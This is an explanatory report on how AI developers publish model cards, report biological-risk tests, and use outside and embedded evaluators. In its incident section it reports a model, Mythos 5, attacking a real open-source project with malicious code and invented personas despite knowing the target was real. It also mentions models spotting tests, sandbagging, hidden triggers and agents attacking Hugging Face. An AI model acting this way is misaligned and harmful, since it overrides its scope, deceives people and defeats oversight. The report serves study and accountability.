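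Google soon handled another experimental release more cautiously. It gave Deep Think, a stronger reasoning mode for Gemini 2.5 Pro, to trusted testers first while it ran more safety evaluations. In a statement quoted by SecurityBrief US, Google said it did this because it was "defining the frontier".

### Cards since then

Both Google and xAI have become more prompt in publishing model cards. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card*, published in September 2025, states that the company tested a nearly final version of the model before release. The card for Gemini 3 Pro is dated November 18, 2025, the day the model launched, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* covers severe risks separately.

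The newer cards also cover more. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 7, 2026) includes assessments of cybersecurity, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A longer Grok card lists four cybersecurity tests and at least five on biology and chemistry.

Google DeepMind's public list, *Model cards*, includes many small models that would never count as frontier, such as Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. This weakens the case for giving GPT-4.1 no document. Google has kept publishing cards while releasing models quickly. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) dates the launch of Gemini 3.8 Flash to September 2, 2026, three weeks after 3.7 Flash, and Google's list has a card from August 13 that fits the earlier launch.

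The promises themselves remain vague. In Seoul the companies had also agreed to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 of these against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%. Phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" often made it hard to tell whether a company had kept its commitments. This vagueness matters more now that laws in Europe and California refer to the frameworks.

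Google's list gives the date each card was last updated, and each update replaces the previous version. PauseAI had to link to Internet Archive copies to show what Google had disclosed about Gemini 2.5 Pro in April 2025.

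## Demonstration: how developers report biological risk tests

A model card can come out on time, full of numbers, and still not support its main conclusion. In its card for o3 (April 2025), OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to work out why laboratory experiments have gone wrong. Readers could reasonably conclude that o3 was no better than o1 at this. But OpenAI had used a version of the test with one correct answer per question. SecureBio, the biosecurity organization behind the test, later gave both models a harder version, in which they had to choose all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. This time o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, suggest that the easier version may have hit its ceiling. (OpenAI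 could not have warned readers that it was departing from SecureBio's recommended method, because SecureBio had not published it yet.)

Readers also need to know which threat a test is about. A model that helps a beginner follow a known method poses a different danger from one that helps a state laboratory design something new. Sample questions show how hard the test is and how relevant it is to the threat. Readers also need to know how developers elicited the model's capabilities, and they need an uncertainty range to judge whether a difference between two scores could be due to chance.

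Even a precise score is hard to interpret without a human comparison. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared its results on six chemistry and biology tests only with those of earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that the model had improved but not whether it was good. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts. Gemini beat the experts on three of the tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The virology comparison is unfair to the humans, who took the harder version of the test, but the results still look much more worrying than they did in Google's chart.

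Finally, the developer should say in advance which result would change its decision. Otherwise it can treat a low score as evidence that the model is safe and still dismiss a high score by saying that the test was too easy.

### What STREAM asks for

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, turned these needs into a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. The co-authors include Bommasani, who led the first transparency index, and staff of METR and SecureBio. STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups:

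| Group | Criteria | What a report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat and capability tested, the scores that would show danger or safety, and a sample question with an answer |
| Construction and grading | 9 | The number and format of questions, who wrote the answer key, and how people or software graded the answers |
| Elicitation | 3 | The model version, the safeguards switched on during the test, and the methods used to get the best performance |
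| Model performance | 3 | Average or maximum scores, uncertainty, and results under other test conditions |
| Baseline | 5 | How well people did, who they were and what help they had, or a reason for leaving people out |
| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion, what would have changed it, forecasts, time for review, and disagreements |

Some of the criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most about 23 apply to any one test.

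Each criterion earns half a point at the minimum level and one point at the full level. For the sample question, the minimum is one question and one answer, and the developer gets full credit by also saying whether the question is typical of the test. For thresholds, the minimum is to say whether the test could give strong evidence that a dangerous capability is present or absent. For full credit, the developer must state the threshold scores, give its reason for them, and say whether it chose them before or after running the test. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion.

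STREAM does not require developers to publish dangerous information. A developer can black out parts of a sample question. It can also withhold a sensitive detail without losing credit if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and that body confirms in the report that the work was sound.

STREAM grades only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for thoroughly describing a useless test. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using the standard to judge whether a model is safe. The information also has to be in the report itself. If the scientists who made a test published scores for human experts, the developer gets no credit for them until it copies them into its own report. This rule is strict, but complying takes developers very little work and saves readers from searching through a dozen papers.

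### Three cards scored against the standard

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the spring 2025 cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chosen partly because they had more detail than most. The o3 card at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk. No test in the Opus 4 card met more than 11 of 23, and no test in the Gemini card met more than 5 of 19.

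For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one of the three cards met the criterion partly or fully, so developers could easily close many of the gaps by copying each other. For example, Google gave labelled confidence intervals for the virology test but no human scores, while Anthropic and OpenAI gave human scores but no labelled confidence intervals.

None of the cards met the other seven criteria. None had a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons. Without a sample question, readers cannot tell whether the set calls for looking up facts or for planning and reasoning.

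All three scorers had helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that other people could disagree with some of their judgments. To reduce this problem, two people scored most tests separately, and the companies' safety teams were sent the results for objections before publication. The scorers excluded human uplift trials because the first version of STREAM has only provisional advice about them. The scores therefore omit what may be the most informative test in any of the three cards.

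### The Claude Opus 4 uplift trial

Anthropic describes the trial in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, which it released on May 22, 2025. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources. The other participants could also use a version of Claude that had extended thinking and research tools but no safeguards. Anthropic recruited the participants through the contractors SepalAI and Mercor. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

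The control group averaged 25% ± 13%, the group with Opus 4 averaged 63% ± 13%, and the group with Sonnet 4 averaged 42% ± 11%. Anthropic divides each model group's average by the control group's to get an "uplift" of 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. Every participant made at least one critical error, so no plan would have worked as written.

Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this at all. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compared seven developers in July, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, and credited only Anthropic with a human uplift trial.

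Although STREAM was not written for such trials, its six groups are still a useful checklist:

| Group | What Anthropic reports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The kind of attacker, the thresholds, and a warning that written plans are a weak stand-in for real attempts | A sample of the task or a plan, and how and when Anthropic chose the thresholds |
| Construction and grading | Deloitte used a detailed rubric | The graders' number and qualifications, how well they agreed, and whether they knew who had used Claude |
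| Elicitation | Safeguards were off, tools were available, and participants got no advice on using them | The participants' experience with AI |
| Model performance | Averages with a ± figure | What ± means, and the exact size of each group |
| Baseline | The control group's score, time limit and resources | The participants' education and incentives, and any check that the control group avoided AI |
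| Interpretation | A conclusion, and the safeguards that followed from it | The combination of results that would have changed the conclusion |

On a strict reading, Anthropic meets the criteria for describing the threat, the safeguards in place, the average scores and the overall conclusion. It partly meets the criterion for thresholds, and fails those for a sample task, the grading process, uncertainty, and results that would have changed its conclusion.

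Anthropic also says that it keeps some thresholds and results private because they are sensitive, and that it shares its complete assessment with outside partners. This covers half of what is needed under STREAM, but the biology section lacks the other half, a statement from one of those partners.

### Why an undefined ± matters

The ± could be the spread among individual participants (the standard deviation), the margin of a 95% confidence interval, or the standard error, which measures the uncertainty in an average. These give very different answers. Assuming nine people in each group, and using a standard approximation for the ratio of two averages, the plausible ranges for the uplift are roughly:

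| Meaning of ± | Opus 4 (reported as 2.53×) | Sonnet 4 (reported as 1.70×) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 1.8 to 3.6 | 1.2 to 2.5 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.4 to 4.4 | 0.9 to 3.0 |
| Standard error | 0.8 to 7.6 | 0.5 to 5.3 |

Anthropic's threshold for acceptable risk was an uplift of 2.8 times or less. For Opus 4, this threshold lies inside the range whatever ± means, so the trial was too small to show whether the model was above or below it. For Sonnet 4, whether the trial supports Anthropic's conclusion depends on what ± means, which Anthropic did not state. If ± is the standard deviation, the trial is decent evidence that Sonnet 4 was below the threshold. On either of the other definitions, the model could have been above it.

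Anthropic's upper threshold was apparently impossible to reach in this test. The company wrote that an uplift of at least 5 times, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. But the control group scored 25%, so even if everyone using Claude had written a perfect plan, their average score would have been only 4 times as high. If "raw uplift" means the difference between the two averages, it could not have exceeded 0.75. Anthropic may have chosen these thresholds before it knew the control group's score, but it doesn't say.

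### From the result to the decision

Opus 4's uplift of 2.53 was below the 2.8 that Anthropic considered acceptable, but the company found it "sufficiently close" that it could not rule out the danger. It released the model under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of stricter protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain weapons of mass destruction and use them. Anthropic called using ASL-3 "a precautionary and provisional action" (quoted in Ho and Berg, 2025, *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*).

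The decision makes sense given the uncertainty, and other results supported it. Deloitte's experts thought Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in parts of the process of acquiring a weapon. Anthropic also ran two sets of virology tasks in which the model worked alone. It treated a score under 50% as evidence of safety, over 80% as evidence of danger, and anything in between as a reason for more testing. Opus 4 scored 83% on one set and 72% on the other.

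Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5% on the same tasks, and both scores fell in the range that called for more testing. It also beat the human experts' average on the virology questions, which was Anthropic's threshold for that test. Anthropic still concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need ASL-3, and it had some reason to, since Deloitte's experts found the model similar to the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 and clearly weaker than Opus 4. But the uplift trial used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that Anthropic thought was probably less capable than the final one.

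Crossing the threshold on the virology questions changed nothing, because Sonnet 3.7 had already crossed it and Anthropic considered the test saturated, meaning too easy to be informative. Anthropic may well be right, but if a developer drops a threshold once its models pass it, the threshold provides no reassurance about later models.

### The charge that reports don't support their claims

Stein-Perlman (2025) made a broader version of this complaint in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, written on June 9 for AI Lab Watch, his website about what AI companies do for safety. He mainly argues that companies publish results that often look alarming, state that the model is not too dangerous, and leave out the reasoning that connects the two.

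His best example is OpenAI's o3. The company reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 did so well that OpenAI said the test was nearing saturation, and on the other three it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI concluded that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but could not yet do so. It did not explain how it knew this, or what score would have shown that o3 could give such help. OpenAI could have argued that answering questions is much easier than working in a laboratory, and it might have been right, but it left readers to supply that argument themselves.

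Stein-Perlman also calls two of Anthropic's thresholds "absurd": the ones for the uplift trial and for the 33 questions about biological weapons. The arithmetic above supports him on the trial. On the questions, Anthropic would have been concerned if the model had matched or beaten experts on more than 80% of them. Opus 4 did better than the experts on 17 of the 33, and Anthropic described this as well below the threshold. But a model exactly as good as an expert would be expected to win only about half the time. By this measure, Opus 4 was roughly at expert level and still nowhere near the level of concern. (Anthropic itself considered the test unreliable because of the human grading.)

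His other complaint is poor elicitation. Meta ran cybersecurity tests on one of its models and concluded it was not dangerous. Other researchers repeated the tests with more effort, and the success rate on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model was not dangerous, but Meta's evidence could not have shown this. He also reports that Google raised Gemini's score on automated AI research from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one, which probably explains the two conflicting figures in its May card.

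He admits that he picked his elicitation examples to make the point, because the companies publish too little for a systematic study. The examples therefore show that bad elicitation happens, but not how often. His claim about missing explanations is better supported, since Reed and colleagues later reached much the same conclusion with a formal rubric.

The companies can reasonably say that they weigh many kinds of evidence, some of it secret, and that a fixed rule could force a bad decision when a test turns out to be flawed. Reed and colleagues accept this. They ask developers only to publish an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, and say that developers should revise their interpretation when they learn something new. This would answer most of Stein-Perlman's objection without binding developers to a fixed rule.

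OpenAI soon changed how it handled doubtful cases, though the criticism may not have been the reason. In July 2025 it released an agent that could browse the web and use a computer. In the *ChatGPT agent* system card, OpenAI says it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but it applied the safeguards for that level of capability anyway. A precautionary decision like this needs much less support from the tests, because the developer no longer has to show that the model is harmless.

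### What had changed by late 2026

Anthropic now takes the same approach with its strongest models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated September 22, has two thresholds for chemical and biological risk, CB-1 for making known weapons and CB-2 for making new ones. Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, so the company no longer needs a trial to show that novices get little help. The dispute is over whether the model has reached CB-2.

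Anthropic says in its executive summary that Opus 5.5 has not reached the CB-2 threshold, because it differed only modestly from an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1, across the company's tests and "did not improve on several of the weaknesses" that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limit how well the model can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic therefore gave Opus 5.5 the same expanded biological safeguards as two other recent models, Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

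Anthropic connects the result to the decision more clearly here than it did for Sonnet 4 in 2025. It identifies the kind of failure that kept the model below the threshold, so a reader can infer that a model without those failures would be treated differently. But Anthropic doesn't say in the summary how many of the weaknesses would have to disappear. The summary also has no biology scores, which is normal for a summary but means that it only describes the argument and doesn't demonstrate it.

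The comparison with an earlier model also carries a risk. In July 2026 Anthropic had similarly judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. In a chain of such comparisons, small and sensible steps can add up to a large change. McCaslin and colleagues warn of this "ratcheting" effect, and Anthropic's Opus 4 card compared the same problem in one of its biology tests to boiling a frog. The remedy is a fixed reference point, such as the performance of human experts. Anthropic's own reference point has changed, as the contents of its August *Risk Report* (2026) list an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons.

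Readers can also compare the cards with a little outside evidence. *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* presents SecureBio's own findings on an OpenAI model from June 2026, which SecureBio tested with OpenAI's biological content filters turned off.

Caution can also keep useful tools from legitimate users, which is another reason to want good evidence. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so ordinary biologists lost access along with any would-be attackers. By November, Anthropic was offering one underlying model in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), everyone can use Fable, which has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, while organizations doing beneficial work in these fields can apply for Mythos.

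Once a developer assumes that its model is dangerous, the public's safety depends mainly on safeguards like these. The first version of STREAM includes criteria for reporting which safeguards were active during a test and how hard the testers tried to get around them, but none for reporting how well the safeguards work after release.

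## Third-party testing shortly before release

Since 2023, several developers have let outsiders test their strongest models shortly before release. The regular testers are METR, which mainly studies what models can do without supervision; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive people; and two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Usually the developer gives the tester access to a near-final version of the model for a few days or weeks, and the tester can send it questions and tasks but cannot examine its internal workings. UK AISI, for example, used simulated scenarios to check whether a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 would misbehave given the chance.

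The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that third-party assessments can confirm a developer's claims, add independence, and supply expertise that the developer lacks. They are still a small part of the evidence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that 68% were internal. The same few outside evaluators appear repeatedly in the cards, and some get money from the developers whose models they help evaluate.

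### What the two sides agree in advance

Developers and testers rarely publish their contracts, so outsiders learn the terms mostly from remarks in the reports published after testing. The choice of tests often depends on whom the developer invites, because each tester has its specialty. For example, a developer that invites only Apollo Research will probably learn a lot about deception but little about viruses.

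The developer and the tester also have to agree on what access and information the tester gets. For instance, a tester that knows the system prompt can tell whether a model failed a dangerous task because it lacked the ability or because it was following an instruction to refuse.

Testers often have very little time. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can run the tests they already have, but they can't do much to adapt them to a new model or repeat the ones that went wrong. But if testers have longer access, the developer may keep changing the model in the meantime, and the version tested in the first week may differ from the one customers get.

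Finally, the contract covers who may edit the report and who may publish it. Developers have good reason to remove trade secrets and instructions for making weapons. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) warns that the two sides may disagree about which findings belong in a public summary, and that these disputes can delay publication or lead to context being removed. Some agreements could also include an exit clause that lets the developer keep bad findings private, so the public learns only that a review took place.

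### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, proposed three access levels so that testers and developers could say more precisely what a tester had received. Each level includes everything in the one above it in this table:

| Access level | What the tester can do | What the developer reveals | Errors the tester can catch |
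|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 (black-box) | Query the model, read its reasoning, switch off safety filters, and use versions without safety training | The system prompt, the safeguards, and brief statements about internal test results | Obvious dangers that the developer missed, and refusals that look like inability |
| AL2 (grey-box) | Train the model further on the tester's own data, and see the probabilities behind its answers | Detailed methods for internal tests | Abilities hidden by weak elicitation, and rare behavior that ordinary querying misses |
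| AL3 (white-box) | Inspect and change the model's internal activity, and examine the safety filters directly | Full internal reports and transcripts, and a breakdown of the training data | Deliberate underperformance, hidden behavior, and misleading internal results |

Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 1,000 attempts. A tester who asks the question 500 times has about a 61% chance (0.999 to the power of 500) of never seeing that answer. With AL2 access, the tester can calculate the answer's probability directly, but only if they think to check that answer.

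Some faults are very hard to find from outside, even with plenty of time. For example, a model might behave well until it receives a secret trigger phrase, which a tester who can only send questions would have to guess. AL3 access might let the tester find signs of the hidden behavior in the model's internal activity. Charnock and colleagues found no case of outside evaluators trying full white-box access on a closed model, so the evidence for its value comes mostly from models that anyone can download.

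More access can also correct overestimates of what a model can do. A tester with little time might mistake a fluke for a dangerous ability, and repeating the test would show that the model can't succeed reliably.

Deeper access carries security risks. The probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and a tester's notes on how to defeat the safety filters would help criminals. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and giving testers temporary accounts with limited permissions. They consider AL2 "clearly within reach", which is plausible, since companies have already offered most of its parts separately.

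All three levels require at least 20 business days, the period that the European Union's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations. So the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not get even AL1, which Charnock and colleagues call current best practice. Charnock and colleagues are also a little inconsistent about time. They say that AL1 testers lack the time to design their own tests or repeat failed ones, but they expect AL2 testers to do both within the same minimum period.

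### What testers should disclose about themselves

Readers need to know about the tester as well as the access the tester had. *Audit Cards* asks evaluators to report their expertise and track record, how they were chosen, who paid them, and what incentives the payment created. They should also state how much time, computing power and money they had, and whether anyone independent reviewed their methods. Individual testers can stay anonymous if the report describes the team as a whole.

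Testers should say what would make their findings obsolete, such as substantial further training or a new set of tools. Otherwise, a developer can keep citing a reassuring test of a model it has since changed.

Staufer, Yang and two co-authors, who proposed the cards, scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to early 2025, giving each item 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a thorough account. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what was evaluated and 1.15 for explaining how, but only 0.35 for access and resources and 0.15 for the integrity of the process, which covers selection and payment.

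All seven reports in the sample from outside testers (METR, Apollo Research and the government institutes) scored zero on integrity. The only three reports that scored above zero came from developers, two from Google and one from Cohere. The scores measure disclosure, so a zero doesn't show that a tester had a conflict of interest. But independence is the main reason to trust an outside tester over the developer, and these seven reports gave readers almost no way to check it.

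### METR's report on GPT-5

METR was more open about its terms in *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, which it published when OpenAI released the model in August 2025. METR examined whether GPT-5 could cause a catastrophe by speeding up AI research more than tenfold, by sustaining itself and spreading outside human control, or by misleading its evaluators and sabotaging later AI development.

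METR got access four weeks, or about 20 business days, before the release. It could read the model's reasoning as well as its answers, which helps a tester distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that isn't trying. OpenAI also provided background information and written assurances. According to Charnock and colleagues, one assurance was that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results.

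The main measurement was a "time horizon", the length of software task at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long skilled people need to complete it. For GPT-5, METR estimated a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a plausible range of roughly 1 to 4.5 hours. METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and most jobs are messier, so the estimate does not mean that GPT-5 could work alone for two hours on any task.

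METR concluded that GPT-5 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe in any of the three ways. It reasoned that all three would require abilities far beyond those of current models, that GPT-5 had improved on its predecessors only about as much as the existing trend predicted, and that nothing else METR had learned gave it strong reason to doubt its measurements. The wide range around the time horizon hardly affects this argument, since even the top of the range is about half a working day.

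The last part of the argument is weaker because it relies partly on OpenAI's assurances. METR could not inspect the training process or rerun the internal tests. A written assurance is still some evidence, since a company takes a bigger risk by giving a false one than by saying nothing. GPT-5's reasoning also sometimes identified the situation as an evaluation, which may have affected the results.

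METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication. METR attributed this to the sensitive information it had received and said that none of its other published reports had needed such approval. Readers therefore can't rule out that OpenAI asked for changes to the conclusions, though there is no sign that it did. METR deserves credit for disclosing the condition.

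OpenAI's approval right might look like a fair price for the extra information, but later practice suggests that METR need not pay it. For its Frontier Risk Report of 2026, as *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all shared nonpublic information and let METR publish without their approval. Even then, METR removed some supporting context without marking every omission. (Part of that report came from an evaluator with employee-like access, a newer arrangement.)

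### Whether companies respond to the findings

Even an excellent outside test can fail to change anything. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on November 18, 2026, examines whether public evidence shows that companies act on what outsiders find. Casper, Singh and two co-authors collected 449 evaluation reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations from March 2023 to August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings about frontier models.

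They classified 211 of these findings as adverse, meaning that the finding concerned an identifiable model or developer and might be a credible safety hazard by the standards of the developers' own safety frameworks. Of these, 179 also met the researchers' predefined criteria for significant risk. For each of the 179, they checked whether the company had publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access, and attributed it to the finding.

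They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings (86%). Of the 211 adverse findings, 40 had some documented influence on government policy, but only one case involved binding action.

The 86% of serious problems counted as having no response include any that a company fixed quietly or without crediting the tester. This could happen often in pre-release testing, where the developer can change the model before the public sees it and may not want to advertise the original fault. The true rate of response is therefore probably higher than 14%, but nobody outside the companies can say how much higher. The sample also includes academic studies of models already on the market, whose findings a company might never have read, so a lack of response doesn't always mean that the company ignored the problem.

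That uncertainty is itself a good argument for the remedy that Casper and colleagues propose. They compare AI testing with the oversight of food, drugs, energy, transportation and finance, and recommend formal procedures for responding to a finding, fixing the problem and verifying the fix. A developer that had already fixed most of these problems would lose little by having to say so. (Casper also co-authored *Audit Cards* and the proposal for access levels, so the three works are not independent support for stronger outside testing.)

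### The July 2026 incident, as tester and developer described it

Usually the public gets one account of an outside test, or two short summaries that the parties have agreed on. But after a test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, both UK AISI and Anthropic published long accounts of what had gone wrong. The test compared two cyber ranges (simulated networks for hacking exercises) and was not part of a release decision, but UK AISI had the sort of access that trusted testers get. It had switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks and deliberately given the models internet access.

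UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on August 4, describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

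The institute's security team noticed the behavior on July 28, three days after it began, because data was leaving through the Tor anonymity network. The team stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. Before publishing, the institute informed GitHub, which hosts the project, and worked with it to notify the users the model had contacted.

UK AISI also disclosed its own mistakes. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the model to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond the intended scope. Nobody monitored the runs live or told the models not to use the internet to deceive people. The institute added that the faulty prompt could not fully explain the behavior, because the model behaved similarly in some runs where it had the instructions it needed.

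Anthropic first called for a broader discussion of how to test such models safely and promised its own investigation, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). On August 31, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguished the British incident from three that the company had reported itself, in which a misconfiguration had given Claude models internet access.

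Anthropic and the institute both published their analyses on October 23. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) finds unauthorized actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, which matches the institute's total of 10 once the GPT-5.6 Sol run is removed. Anthropic notes that the internet access was deliberate and the safeguards were off, but does not use this to excuse the model. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the company called the behavior severe.

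A tester in this position has some reason to blame the model, and a developer has some reason to blame the test, so it is reassuring that each admitted facts that made it look worse. But their accounts are not fully independent, because the two organizations shared and discussed their findings, and a few researchers on each side worked from the same unredacted transcripts. A larger group saw redacted copies.

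The most charitable explanation was that Mythos 5 had honestly mistaken its targets for characters in the exercise, since it had called them "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) tested this for UK AISI by replaying the incident without internet access. During long tasks, a model periodically replaces its record of earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the evaluation. They then either let the model continue, with software generating realistic responses to its actions, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

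If Mythos 5 had simply been mistaken, the added information should have stopped it. After about four additions, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when left to continue the task, it kept attacking in every replay, even with all 16 additions. Of the six other models in this comparison, all but Claude Opus 5.5 also often attacked in circumstances where they said that doing so would harm real people.

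The researchers then added a section to the summary that explicitly told Mythos 5 not to attack. It still attacked in 3 of 25 replays (12%), down from every replay before the change. The researchers found the remaining attacks concerning, and they are, but the drop is at least as informative. It suggests that a plain prohibition would probably have prevented most of the behavior, so omitting one from the original test looks like a significant mistake.

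Another possible explanation was poor reasoning. Mythos 5 often argued that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude. A human programmer who uses Claude would have the same file, so its presence doesn't show that the maintainer is an AI. But Mythos 5 made more of these bad arguments than less capable Anthropic models did, and all the clearly invalid ones favored the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore think it engaged in "motivated reasoning", probably because it was strongly inclined to finish the task.

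They also built 100 simulated hacking challenges in which models could attack outsiders, to check whether the incident was a one-off. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of its runs, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The other four models did so in at most 1% of runs. The figure for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because its output in 89% of runs described the responses to its actions as fabricated.

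Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also suspected much more often that they were in a test of their alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of its runs. The institute's researchers therefore could not tell whether the newer models had become safer or just better at recognizing tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagreed on this point.

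The replays are better at ruling out an honest mistake than at showing what caused the behavior. They rely heavily on the models' own statements and written reasoning, which may not reflect how a model reaches a decision. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training which favors completing tasks caused the behavior, but they lacked the information about the training process needed to check this. Even a government institute working closely with the developer, with the full transcripts and the model's reasoning, could not determine the cause. The institute is now giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

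## Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI in late 2026

An evaluator working inside Anthropic might have obtained the information about training that the UK AI Security Institute lacked when it investigated Claude Mythos 5. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, on quite different terms.

### Why evaluators wanted to work inside

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why testing a nearly finished model shortly before release isn't enough. First, developers often use a model internally long before they release it, and a misaligned model could do serious harm in that period, for example by tampering with its successor. Second, the risk also depends on the company's practices, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model and how staff respond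 to a warning, and evaluators can't learn about these by questioning the model. Third, a model that recognizes a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use.

Evaluators inside the company can partly avoid the last problem by reading records of the model's everyday work, where it has less reason to suspect a test. They can also examine training. Apollo Research's main example is the attack by OpenAI's AI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in summer 2026. The trouble arose in development, long before outsiders usually see a model, so even an excellent pre-release test would have come too late.

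These arguments don't apply to every risk. Researchers can work from outside the company to find out whether a released model helps novices make a virus. They need to be inside mainly when the danger comes from the company's own use of AI.

### How METR got from reading documents to having a desk

METR gained access to Anthropic in stages. According to its list of updates, METR first reviewed one of Anthropic's risk documents in October 2025. In March 2026 it reviewed an unredacted copy of another, on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage (METR, 2026). That month a METR staff member also spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, and found several new vulnerabilities.

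On May 8, METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February Risk Report, in which the company makes its case about the dangers of its models. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the evidence did not support it. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about how people used the model, and METR criticized its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Its argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely.

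METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had seen only the report's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own evaluations. A careful reader of the public report might have noticed the gap in the argument, but would have had more trouble spotting the miscounted answer.

Later in May, METR published a broader study of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company provided its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and a wide range of private information about how it used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole, so the timing did not depend on a product launch. The companies decided which of their secrets METR could disclose.

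### The September pledges and the White House Accord

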